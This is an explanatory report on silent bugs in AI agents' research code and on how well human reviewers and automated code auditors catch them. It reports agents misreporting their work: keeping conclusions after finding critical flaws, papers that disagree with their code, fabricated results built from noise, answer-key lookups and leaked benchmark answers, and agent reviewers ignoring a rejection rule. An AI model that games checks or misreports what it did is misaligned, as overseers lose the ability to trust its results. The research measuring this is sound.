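Sometimes the agent describes the problem in its own notes. In 34 of the 64 records that Lee and colleagues read, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, then documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, found that its new method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, it acknowledged that it had also missed other targets, then wrote the paper and checked that its records were complete. Lee and colleagues object that the agent stopped pursuing its assigned goal, although reporting a shortfall is honest and a negative result can be a real finding.

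Fei and colleagues report the highest figure. In 660 of their 800 research runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. For example, the building-energy agent described earlier could have fixed its faulty baseline with a one-line change, but it still opened its abstract with the comparison against it. Fei and colleagues think this happens because a self-review is just more text, and nothing in these systems forces the agent to change its report when it finds a fault.

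*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a milder case in which a human expert called an agent's paper dense and heavily hedged, and the agent complained about "a 40-line hedged block" in its own final review.

An automated judge produced the 82.5% figure. Its labels agreed fairly well with human experts' labels overall, but Fei and colleagues consider this family of labels less certain than the others because it depends on judging what the agent had understood. A "critical problem" can also be a weak baseline or a narrow dataset, so the figure is not a count of bugs that agents found and left in place.

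In *FeatureArc*, by contrast, agents rarely noticed their errors but usually fixed the ones they did notice. The agent missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. It noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Three language models assigned these labels by majority vote, and a human reviewer agreed with 56 of the 60 labels checked.

The two results are compatible because the studies selected problems differently. Fei and colleagues started from problems that the agent had written down, so it had seen all of them. Wang and colleagues started from faults that hidden tests had exposed, whether or not the agent knew about them. The same agent can write down that its baseline is weak and miss a wrong formula ten lines away. The second approach is more relevant to silent bugs, although the evidence comes from ordinary software. Agents probably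 leave most silent bugs in place because they never see them, and more often proceed knowingly when the flaw is in the design or the claims.

Fei and colleagues found code that didn't match the reported method in 72.1% of runs. These cases are harder to classify. The report and the code were both in the agent's own folder, and comparing them takes no unusual ability. In most of these runs, the agent could have seen the mismatch but didn't check for it.

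### When agents do notice

Newer models get more of this work right, as the integrity results from *Into the Unknown* show, but they don't necessarily notice more of the mistakes they still make. In *FeatureArc*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of the first stages and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 52.1%. After a failed stage, Claude Opus 5.5 overlooked the error 95.2% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.6%. The stronger agent's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would hide some improvement in its ability to notice them. Still, its lead comes almost entirely from writing better code.

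Agents sometimes catch faults that nobody asked them to look for. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on a self-improving research agent, lists several mistakes that agents found in the operator's files. Two agents reported that a verification program crashed because someone had left placeholders in it, and another noticed that two benchmark files were identical. One traced a "not a number" error to the operator's code and documented a fix. These are selected successes, and the report doesn't count what the agents missed. Two of the mistakes produced visible errors, and none of them were the agents' own.

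Instructions can greatly reduce the share of failures that a strong agent misses. Cao and colleagues added one paragraph telling the agent that its checks were the only thing that would call it back if the program failed. With new programs for the submarine game, the share of failures missed by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fell from 69% to 6%. All 16 new programs checked that rescues kept happening, which none of the earlier ones had done. On a task that involved compiling a daily report from simulated apps, the share missed fell from 95% to 0%. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

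The agents could also repair most of the failures. When the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it fixed 69 of the 77 unreported failures in the submarine game. Its earlier checks therefore fell short mainly because of what it chose to check, not because it was unable to fix the failures.

Another approach is to make the agent consider more than one explanation when an experiment goes wrong. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, a system that proposes three to five possible causes, each tied to evidence from the run. A separate model call, instructed to be sceptical, scores the causes, and a fixed rule then determines whether to change the method, change the experimental design, or drop the hypothesis. SAGE produced usable measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for the same system with a single free-form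 reflection.

Two of the simpler system's failures came from technical faults that the researchers don't attribute to its method. Excluding those topics, the score is 9 out of 10 against 5 out of 10. Many of the recoveries began with programs that had produced no measurements, so they are weak evidence about silent bugs.

On a statistics topic, SAGE first repaired a program that didn't run. It then noticed that different experimental conditions gave outputs identical to the last bit, and concluded that the code wasn't varying the conditions. On a forecasting topic, it traced an implausible error score to a wrong denominator in the formula. The simpler system only tried to refine its code, at most twice per topic, and never reconsidered the method or the design.

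SAGE missed some errors. On a biology topic, a defect survived three consecutive redesigns, and one paper named a different dataset from the one the code had used. Ma and colleagues designed the diagnosis to start from a run that already looks like a failure, such as one with no measurements or a score that does not change, so a bug that produced a believable improvement would not trigger it.

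## Why do reviewers not notice?

Suppose an agent tests whether a steering vector improves a model's answers, but a mismatched setting name leaves the vector at zero strength, as in the earlier example. The script saves scores of 61.4% for the baseline and 61.9% for the "steered" model, and the agent builds the table, figure, abstract and discussion from that one results file. A reviewer can check that the abstract agrees with the table, that the sample is large enough and that "no significant effect" follows from the numbers. All three checks will pass, because the error is in a line of code that the paper doesn't include.

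Reviewers can detect a bug from a paper's text only when a number contradicts something they already know. The conference reviewers in the MLR-Bench study noticed some implausible results this way, but most silent bugs produce more believable numbers.

### What the logs and code add

Luo and colleagues measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing more than the paper. They assembled 200 cases for each of four flaws from projects by two agent systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2. Half the cases for each flaw contained it. The researchers planted flaws that were rare or absent in the agents' own work. For a data leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match.

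The reviewer was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions named the flaw to look for and gave rules for recognising it. The table shows how often it was right. Guessing would score 50%.

| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Unsuitable or selectively reported metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
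| Picking the result with the best test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Most of these flaws are methodological. An agent that picks easy datasets or reports only its best run may have written correct code, and the flaw shows up in the logs, which record the decision. The planted data leak is the closest to a silent bug, since the program runs normally but splits the data wrongly. It also shows the largest gain, 34.5 percentage points. Luo and colleagues describe altering the code and the logs for these cases but not the paper, so a reviewer with only the paper had nothing to find, as is true of most silent bugs.

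The 74% probably overstates how well this reviewer would do on real bugs. A real reviewer isn't told which fault to look for, and doesn't get a set of papers in which half have that fault. Even with the logs and code, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects and caught 78.3% of the flawed ones. At those rates, if only one paper in ten had the flaw, the model would flag 78 of every 1,000 papers correctly and 270 wrongly, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

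Newer models are much better at this kind of search, though they still can't find a bug in code they aren't given. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the share of errors the best automated checker detected on a benchmark of policy research rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months.

### Broken and corrected papers look alike

A reviewer who sees only the text also has trouble telling whether the researchers have dealt with a problem. The evidence comes from the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. In that study, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks and reviewed one another's studies. Maier (2026) summarises the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

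The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the revisions disclosed the limitation. An editor who received the objection therefore learned almost nothing about whether a draft was still broken. The agent editor attributed this to such referees being unable to "tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

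Reading the code worked better. When the referees ran out of credits, the agent editor opened the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a fault in each. The faults would not stop a program from running, but they meant that the code did not do what the submission claimed. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another study, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

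The editor's warning prompted another agent to check its own submission. The agent found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the study. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

Three submissions from one queue can't show how common such faults are. In a larger exercise, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the agents had deposited. These checks overturned the study's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). Referees' severity ratings were somewhat informative, but they were a poor substitute for running the checks.

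Recomputing results from saved output files can catch copying mistakes but not a fault in the code that produced those files. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, and their audits reproduced every headline claim they tested from those files. At one point, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it gets too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. If those errors were in the saved files, recomputing the plot would have reproduced the collapse.

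### Judging papers with the workspace open

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews of the manuscript with reviews of the whole project. In its setup, ResearchArena, three coding agents (Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers.

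An automated reviewer from Stanford first scored each manuscript from 0 to 10. Then all three coding agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper together with its files and the earlier reviews.

| Author of the papers | Score from manuscript | Score with workspace open | Papers that didn't match their artifacts |
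|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Judging by the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The same reviewer gave those human submissions an average score of 5.42. After the inspection, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top venue.

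The fall in scores is weak evidence about the effect of workspace access, because the reviewers also changed. Codex gave an average score of 2.9 across all the papers, and Kimi Code gave 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with access, the average score would have risen for all three authors. A controlled test would have had the same reviewers score the papers with and without the workspace files.

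The manuscript reviewer also had trouble judging papers in general. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 human submissions to ICLR. The gap between the average scores of accepted and rejected papers was 1.52 points for human reviewers but only 0.25 points for the automated reviewer. Some of its optimism about the agents' papers may therefore come from poor judgment rather than missing files.

The mismatch rates come from the human inspection and are more useful. They give the share of papers whose numbers disagreed with the saved results, or whose described components or settings disagreed with the code. Kimi Code's rate is 77%, about 15 times Codex's, although both are averages over only 39 papers. Codex tended to run small, cautious experiments, so it had less to misreport. The researchers designed the study and inspected the papers themselves, and an outside team might have judged some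 mismatches differently.

Many of these mismatches were not bugs. In one of Kimi Code's papers, the program generated "results" by adding random variation to prewritten benchmark scores. Another of its papers, on scheduling work across processors, comes closer to a silent bug. The code made mistakes when it sorted tasks using the processor's hardware counters, and the result files conflicted with the described method. As in the earlier audits, a bug that the agent described faithfully would not have counted as a mismatch.

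Reviewing agents with access to the files didn't always act on a problem, either. One of Claude Code's papers described an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. The agents' instructions listed a disagreement between the paper and the results file as grounds for automatic rejection, but the agents gave this paper an average score of 5.33. That was well above Claude Code's usual 4.60 and slightly below the 5.60 the paper got when it was reviewed from the manuscript alone.

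### Code that reviewers have but don't read

Human reviewers often receive the code but don't open it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied reviews of 82 human-written papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms by the journals' human reviewers and by three AI reviewers. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files and the source code, which 74% of the papers included.

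Of 132 comments by the scientists on what the AI reviewers did well, 28 praised a reviewer for inspecting the code. In several cases, the inspection exposed programming errors, leaked test data or a method that differed from the one in the text. In a paper on modelling electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 noticed that the central formula and the written algorithm disagreed. The code could run in either of two modes, so readers couldn't tell which version had produced the results. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and said of checking code, "I am not doing it on a regular basis", citing the time it takes.

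The comments show that reading code can expose problems hidden by the text, but they are not a count of bugs. Every AI reviewer had access to the code, so the study can't show how many problems they would have found without it. No one established how many bugs the reviewers missed, either.

The scientist's reluctance is understandable, because there is a lot of code to read. The median paper came with 18 code files, and the average was almost 300 because a few projects were huge. At ten minutes per file, a careful reader would need three hours for the median paper and about 50 hours for a project of average size. Reviewers would have to do this on top of reading the paper, and most of them are unpaid.

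Adding reviewers helps less than it might seem. One human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the criticisms that another raised about the same paper, so whether someone spots a problem depends partly on who reviews the paper. AI reviewers can read every file, but they tend to notice the same things as each other. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched in about 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two people.

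AI reviewers can also take up the time they are meant to save, because someone has to check their criticisms. In the study by Kim and colleagues, between 82% and 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. In 37 comments, the scientists noted that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes this problem on a larger scale. A project used Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 659 astrophysics papers in detail and announced 872 major errors. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a statement that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not consider it an error. We can't tell from a few hand-picked cases how many of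 the 872 claims are wrong, but an expert has to spend time settling each one.

### Teams that can't explain their own code

A reviewer inside a research team usually has every file and can ask the person responsible, but that person may not know the answer if an agent wrote the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding it, reading its code and debugging.

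Bodkin and colleagues analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI to see whether review is becoming less thorough. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the share of changes that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detectable AI use and 36% for changes with it. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes through automation, the share of changes that anyone reviewed fell below 30%.

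Comments per line could have fallen without reviewers becoming lazier. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as before. If reviewers wrote the same total number of comments, the rate per line would drop to about 36% of its earlier level, close to what happened. The extra code may also need fewer comments. The figures describe activity in open-source projects and don't measure whether anyone understood the code.

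Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test directly whether a team understands its own work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and study it without telling the team. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for up to about 90 minutes. The team could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. For each important part of the design, the code and the process, at least one person would have to show a thorough understanding. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't.

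If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team closed the gap. The auditors could check a random sample of projects instead of all of them. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would take 90 audits.

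No company has tried the audits, and those calculations concern the chance of finding a team that doesn't understand its work, not the chance of finding a bug. A team can describe its plan perfectly and still have a bug. For example, a researcher might correctly explain that a steering function is meant to add a vector at layer 12, unaware that a missing "return" makes it do nothing. The audit would catch this only if the auditor had read that line or asked for proof that the output changed. The error in the earlier missing-metrics example was also found only when someone opened the code.

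### Access, time or understanding?

A reviewer notices a bug only by getting the code, reading the relevant part and recognising what is wrong with it. As a rough model,

chance of noticing = a × r × u

where a is the share of papers that come with code, r is the chance that the reviewer reads the faulty part, and u is the chance that someone who reads it recognises the bug. In the table, a starts at the 74% from the Nature-family papers. The other values are invented.

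| Scenario | a | r | u | Bugs noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 74% | 10% | 50% | 3.7% |
| Every paper comes with code | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Every reader recognises the bug | 74% | 10% | 100% | 7.4% |
| Every reviewer reads all the code | 74% | 100% | 50% | 37.0% |

If reviewers have no access (a is zero), even a skilled one with unlimited time will miss the bug, which is why Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with AI-generated papers. When authors do supply code, time is probably the main limit for human reviewers. The direct evidence for a low r is thin, since it consists largely of scientists' remarks about their own habits, but the number of files makes those remarks believable.

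AI reviewers can raise r a great deal at little cost. The remaining difficulty is raising u and sorting real bugs from false alarms. Agents gave the 87-benchmark paper a good score even though they had its files and were explicitly told to compare them with the text, so neither lack of access nor lack of reading time explains that result. Access is rarely the problem within research teams either, where the people who approve the code are short of both time and understanding.

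Recognising a bug also requires knowing what the code was supposed to compute. A reviewer of an agent's experiment usually learns this from the paper, but the same agent wrote the paper, sometimes by describing what the faulty code does. The reviewer could compare the code with the user's original request and the agent's first plan, which predate the bug.

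## How well do automated code auditors find these bugs?

An automated code auditor is a language-model agent that reads a paper and its code and reports faults in the code or differences between the two. Published tests of these auditors seem to contradict one another. The best model in one test caught 99% of the errors, while an auditor in another flagged more than two thirds of the correct programs it read.

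### How an audit works

Suppose a paper reports an average of 84.2% over five random seeds. The auditor lists this as a claim to check, searches the repository for the script that produced the number, and finds a loop that sets the seed to 42 every time. It then runs two rounds of the loop and compares the trained weights. If they are identical, it files a finding that cites the sentence in the paper, the line in the script and the output of the test. A second agent then tries to refute the finding, for example by looking for a later line that changes the seed.

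Finding the right script can be hard in a large repository. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a checklist in which authors name the code and command that produced each table and figure. The agent also compares the checklist with the code, because authors sometimes make mistakes in the checklist. Some authors submit only a demonstration or a trained model, so the agent can't check the training code.

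Auditors also differ in what they accept as evidence. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) separates an agent's testimony, such as its account of its tests, from grounded evidence, which the reviewing system gets by running a check itself. *TestJack* (2026) audits code that has already passed a benchmark's tests. Its auditor must look for branches that the tests never run and back every claim with concrete evidence, such as an exact line of code or a script whose output differs from the specification. A separate agent then compares the auditor's new tests with the task's instructions and decides which to keep.

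A second pass that tries to refute each finding can remove false alarms, but it can also discard real bugs. Suppose the first pass reports 100 findings, of which 60 are real, and the second pass discards 35 of the 40 false ones and 10 of the 60 real ones. The share of findings that are real rises from 60% to 91% (50 of 55), but the report loses ten real bugs. *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar validating pass on ordinary software, and about 78% of the bugs its agent reported were real.

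### Why recall and precision belong together

Recall is the share of real errors that an auditor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors:

recall = correct flags / all real errors

precision = correct flags / all flags

*ReproBridge* (2026) reports both precision and recall for the same set of outcomes. Two people checked 818 outcomes of tasks based on the code of eight papers and judged 39 of them invalid. OpenAI's Codex flagged 35 outcomes as invalid and was right about 31, so its precision was 88.6% and its recall was 79.5%. Either measure alone can mislead, since an auditor that flagged all 818 outcomes would have perfect recall but 4.8% precision, and one that correctly flagged a single outcome would have perfect precision but 2.6% recall.

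Precision is easier to measure than recall, because a person only has to check what the auditor flagged. To measure recall, someone has to know which errors the auditor missed. For example, in the Chain-of-Evidence audit by Meng and colleagues, people reviewed every flag from three of the four checks. Reviewing flags corrects false alarms but doesn't find missed errors. Researchers therefore often plant errors and count how many an auditor finds.

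### From 30% to 99% on single planted errors

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott work on Project APE, which generated 1,000 economics papers on public policy between January and April 2026. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code wrote the analysis scripts and the papers, and models from several companies reviewed them. To find out whether automated checkers could be trusted with so many papers, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built a benchmark from their list of error types, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects).

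The rise in recall from about 30% to 99%, mentioned earlier, was measured on papers with a single planted error each. It began with the first reasoning models in early 2025. By February 2026 the best models caught about five in six errors, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July 2026. Over the past year, the lowest price of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90.

The 99% figure covers research errors in general, so it doesn't give the recall for bugs in code. A policy paper might report an effect of 15 percentage points, based on census data and a particular type of regression, and any of those details could be wrong with or without a coding mistake. If one planted error in 20 were in code, a model could miss a fifth of the coding errors and still score 99% overall by catching all the others.

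Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with a different model, Codex 5.5 at its high setting, because it had the best recall when they selected it. The two results therefore come from different checkers. If Codex 5.6 Sol also raised four false findings per paper, only about one in five of its findings would be correct.

Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error. That matters for agents' code, which can contain several bugs at once, such as the 14 that a reviewing model corrected in Amazon's training script. The models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

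### Findings that researchers could confirm

AuditOwl, which Iversen, Nasri and colleagues present in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, looks for existing problems in research code. The team randomly sampled 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and code was available for 87 of them. After a second pass that tried to refute its findings, AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. It wrote a runnable check for about half of its findings.

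Eleven machine learning researchers then judged 120 findings on 30 of the papers. They considered two findings (1.7%) incorrect and another ten trivial. If the findings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of incorrect findings would run from about 0.2% to 6%. Several findings can come from the same repository, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

The sample is strong evidence of AuditOwl's precision. If it is representative, about 599 of the 609 findings are correct. But nobody searched the repositories for errors that AuditOwl had missed, so its recall is unknown. Recall would be 86% if the repositories contained 700 real discrepancies and 10% if they contained 6,000.

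Most of the findings were problems other than bugs. The largest groups were missing code and mismatches between the paper and the code, although Iversen and colleagues also report technical bugs and serious methodological problems. It's much harder to confirm that a formula is wrong than that a script is missing. Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it tried to trace, so many bugs may be in code that it didn't find.

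### What a flag means for scientific code

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how often an auditor flags defective code and how often it flags correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code as solutions to SciCode, a benchmark that divides scientific problems into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists. Dong counted the 150 solutions that passed the tests for their step as correct and the 81 that failed as defective.

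The auditor was GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company. It read each solution eight times, without running the code or seeing the tests, and a solution counted as flagged if the auditor reported a serious problem in any reading. It flagged 87.7% of the defective solutions and 68.7% of the correct ones.

The auditor flagged some correct solutions because the task description began with the whole research problem. Each solution covered only one step, so the auditor reported the rest as missing. Dong rewrote the description to make clear which step was under review and left the programs unchanged. The auditor then flagged 72.8% of the defective solutions and 36.0% of the correct ones.

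How reliable a flag is depends on how common defects are. If 300 of 1,000 solutions are defective, the auditor in the original setting would flag 263 of them and 481 of the 700 correct ones. Only 35% of its 744 flags would be on defective code. Picking solutions at random would find defective code 30% of the time, so a flag adds very little information.

| Setting | Defective code flagged | Correct code flagged | Share of flagged code that is defective | Share of unflagged code that is defective |
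|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 35% | 14% |
| One step, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 46% | 15% |
| One step, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 57% | 17% |

The last two columns assume that 30% of solutions are defective. If only 10% were, the share of flagged solutions that are defective would fall to 12% in the first row and 26% in the last. In the original setting, not being flagged is more informative than being flagged, because it lowers the chance of a defect from 30% to 14%.

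Having the auditor read the code more times finds more defects but also gives it more chances to flag correct code. A team that plans to check every flag by hand might therefore prefer one reading to eight, unless a missed bug would have serious consequences.

Some of the flags on "correct" code may have been right. Dong had a sample of 20 of these flags examined. Some pointed to real differences between the code and the description of the step, and others to contradictions in the benchmark, whose reference answers are sometimes wrong. The sample didn't establish how many of the flags identified real bugs.

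### Why the results differ

| Test | Material | Errors | How the evaluators knew what was wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | AI-written policy papers | One planted in each paper | They knew which error the paper contained | 99% recall |
| AuditOwl | Human-written machine learning papers and their code | Whatever the authors had left | Researchers judged each finding | 1.7% of judged findings incorrect |
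| SciCode solutions | AI-written code for single steps | Whatever the model got wrong | Numerical tests | 87.7% of defective and 68.7% of correct solutions flagged |

The three results are compatible because an auditor can find nearly every planted error and still flag a lot of sound work. Dong cites a study by Chelate and Heuer in which language models almost always found the planted flaws in statistical scripts, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. At those rates, if 30% of scripts were flawed, 46% to 72% of the flagged scripts would actually contain a flaw.

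The difference between AuditOwl's low error rate and GPT-5.6 Terra's many flags on correct code is also smaller than it looks, because the two were measured differently. Researchers judged each of AuditOwl's findings separately, while Dong's flag rate counts any program that received at least one serious objection. By that measure, AuditOwl would probably have flagged most of its 87 repositories, since it raised an average of between four and five findings of medium or high severity per repository. A flag would then do little to distinguish one repository from another, even if every finding were correct.

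The two evaluations also define a correct finding differently. If an auditor correctly points out that a program departs from its description, the researchers who judged AuditOwl would accept the finding, but Dong counts it as a false alarm if the program passes its tests. AuditOwl also runs code to support many of its findings and discards any it can refute, while GPT-5.6 Terra only read the solutions.

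### Planted errors and natural ones

A benchmark with planted errors is useful only if those errors are about as hard to find as real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) controls the difficulty directly. For each paper, it creates one clean copy and three copies with four errors each. The errors concern mathematics, numbers, citations or more general matters, and range from subtle to blatant. The clean copies make it possible to estimate false positives. The mix of errors may not match that in real papers.

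An auditor's recall can depend heavily on the mix of blatant and subtle errors. Suppose an auditor finds every blatant error and 40% of subtle ones. With equal numbers of each, its recall is 70%. If nine out of ten errors in real papers are subtle, its recall on those papers is 46%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, proposes weighting each kind of error by how often it occurs in a random sample of real papers. Nobody has those frequencies for agents' silent bugs, because none of the audits described earlier counted each kind separately.

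*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests audit agents on errors planted in reports rather than in code. Each error is a changed number or sample size, a missing caveat, or a claim of a validation step that never took place. An auditor could catch all of these by comparing the report with the records and still miss a wrong loss function in the code.

Auditors have done worse on natural errors than on planted ones, though the tests on natural errors are older. In *SciCoQA* (January 2026), the best model found 46.7% of the real differences between papers and their code, of which there were 92 according to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a Stanford talk. A month later, the best models in CRED found about 83% of planted errors, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to planting. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025) used 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction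 or retraction. Dong reports that no model exceeded 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision on them, but those models are now far out of date.

Silent bugs are also the ones left after the agent has usually removed those that caused crashes or failed its tests. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this selection can be in computer chips. It reports on 564 bugs planted in four components of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Only 68 of them changed the behaviour of a part that the tests exercised without causing any test to fail. A system that used a language model to compare the test records with the specification confirmed 41 of those 68, or 60%. An auditor could miss most of the 68 and still have high recall on all 564.

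Another of Dong's experiments used naturally occurring errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions and saw some of the tests for them. Dong kept 110 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of these in a single reading and 30.0% over eight readings, along with 16.0% of correct solutions.

These bugs are much more like an agent's silent bugs than most planted errors are, and the auditor's recall on them is far below 99%. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each bug, eight readings would have caught about 60% of them. They caught about 30%, so the auditor tended to miss the same bugs each time.

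Auditing models from three families missed the same 57 of the 110 defective solutions in every reading. Two models reviewed those cases, and both rated the task description as unclear about the correct output in 44 of them. No person checked these ratings, which were made after the results were known. If the ratings are right, a better auditor would help only to a limited extent, because the descriptions lacked the information needed to recognise those bugs.

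Instructions to the auditor also made a large difference. Dong added a sentence telling the auditor to look for behaviour that the visible tests didn't cover. On a subset of 56 defective solutions, the number flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25. Flags on correct code also seemed to rise, by 12.5 percentage points, though the interval for that increase included zero.

### Shared blind spots

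A second opinion on a code audit is less useful when it comes from the same model. In October 2025, Claude Code audited a submission to Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rated the submission high risk and flagged models used in its code, such as "gpt-5" and "o3", as missing from OpenAI's public interface. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of o3 from April 2025 and GPT-5 from August 2025, so both models existed before the audit. The auditing model's training data probably predated both. A second agent built on the same model and asked to refute the objection would probably have agreed with it unless it looked the names up.

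The more serious risk is that the auditor misreads the task in the same way as the agent that wrote the code, as in the cases described earlier. Planted errors are a poor test of this because they don't come from a misreading by the writing agent that the auditor could share. In CRED, the best checker was an OpenAI model reading papers that Claude had written, so its 99% doesn't show how well a model checks its own work.

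Dong's experiment on scientific code, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 also audited its own solutions, provides some evidence. When the description covered the whole problem, Haiku flagged about 41% of the defective solutions and 27.3% of the correct ones. When it named a single step, Haiku flagged about 26% and 18.0%. Haiku's recall was 46.9 percentage points below GPT-5.6 Terra's in both settings, but it also flagged fewer correct solutions. In the whole-problem setting, Haiku was 1.5 times as likely to flag a defective solution as a correct one, compared with 1.3 times for GPT-5.6 Terra. In the single-step setting, the ratio was 1.4 for Haiku and 2 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

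The evidence for a shared blind spot is mixed. The two models may differ in ability, and Dong's system also ran them differently. Haiku's settings made it give nearly the same answer every time, so it gained little from eight readings.

On the short Python functions, which model flagged more of the defective solutions depended on whether minor findings counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same company as Haiku, reported serious problems in 4 of the 110 defective solutions, while GPT-5.6 Terra reported them in 33. When minor findings also counted, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the defective solutions and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 34.5%, but Sonnet also flagged more of the correct code, 34.0% against 19.3%.

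Combining models from different companies catches more bugs but also flags more correct code. Twenty readings by three families of models flagged 48.2% of the defective functions and 36.0% of the correct ones. Forty readings by six families still missed 32 of the 110 defective functions. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one model to attack another's economic theory, makes the related point that failing to refute a claim doesn't show that the claim is true.

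Dong's own project had a silent bug that got past its reviewers. Claude agents designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the reports. In a study of whether clearer task descriptions help auditors, the code showed the auditor the wrong program for 384 readings because it looked up programs by problem instead of by individual solution. The automated checks confirmed that the program was identical in every experimental condition, but they missed the bug because every condition had the same wrong program. The agent found the mistake when it noticed on a rating sheet that one program returned exactly the answer its hidden tests were supposed to have rejected.

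## Which checks catch silent bugs while the experiment is being run?

A code audit starts from finished work, but while the experiment is still running, the agent can also change one input and see whether the output responds as it should. Such a check often takes seconds. Many of these checks began as habits among machine learning engineers, and detection rates have been measured for only a few.

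### Values known in advance

An untrained ten-class classifier should start with a cross-entropy loss near ln 10, or about 2.30. Checking this takes a single batch. If the code sums the losses of 64 examples instead of averaging them, the first loss will be about 147. If the model has 1,000 outputs instead of ten, the first loss will be about 6.91. This check doesn't catch wrong labels, because an untrained model gives every label about the same probability.

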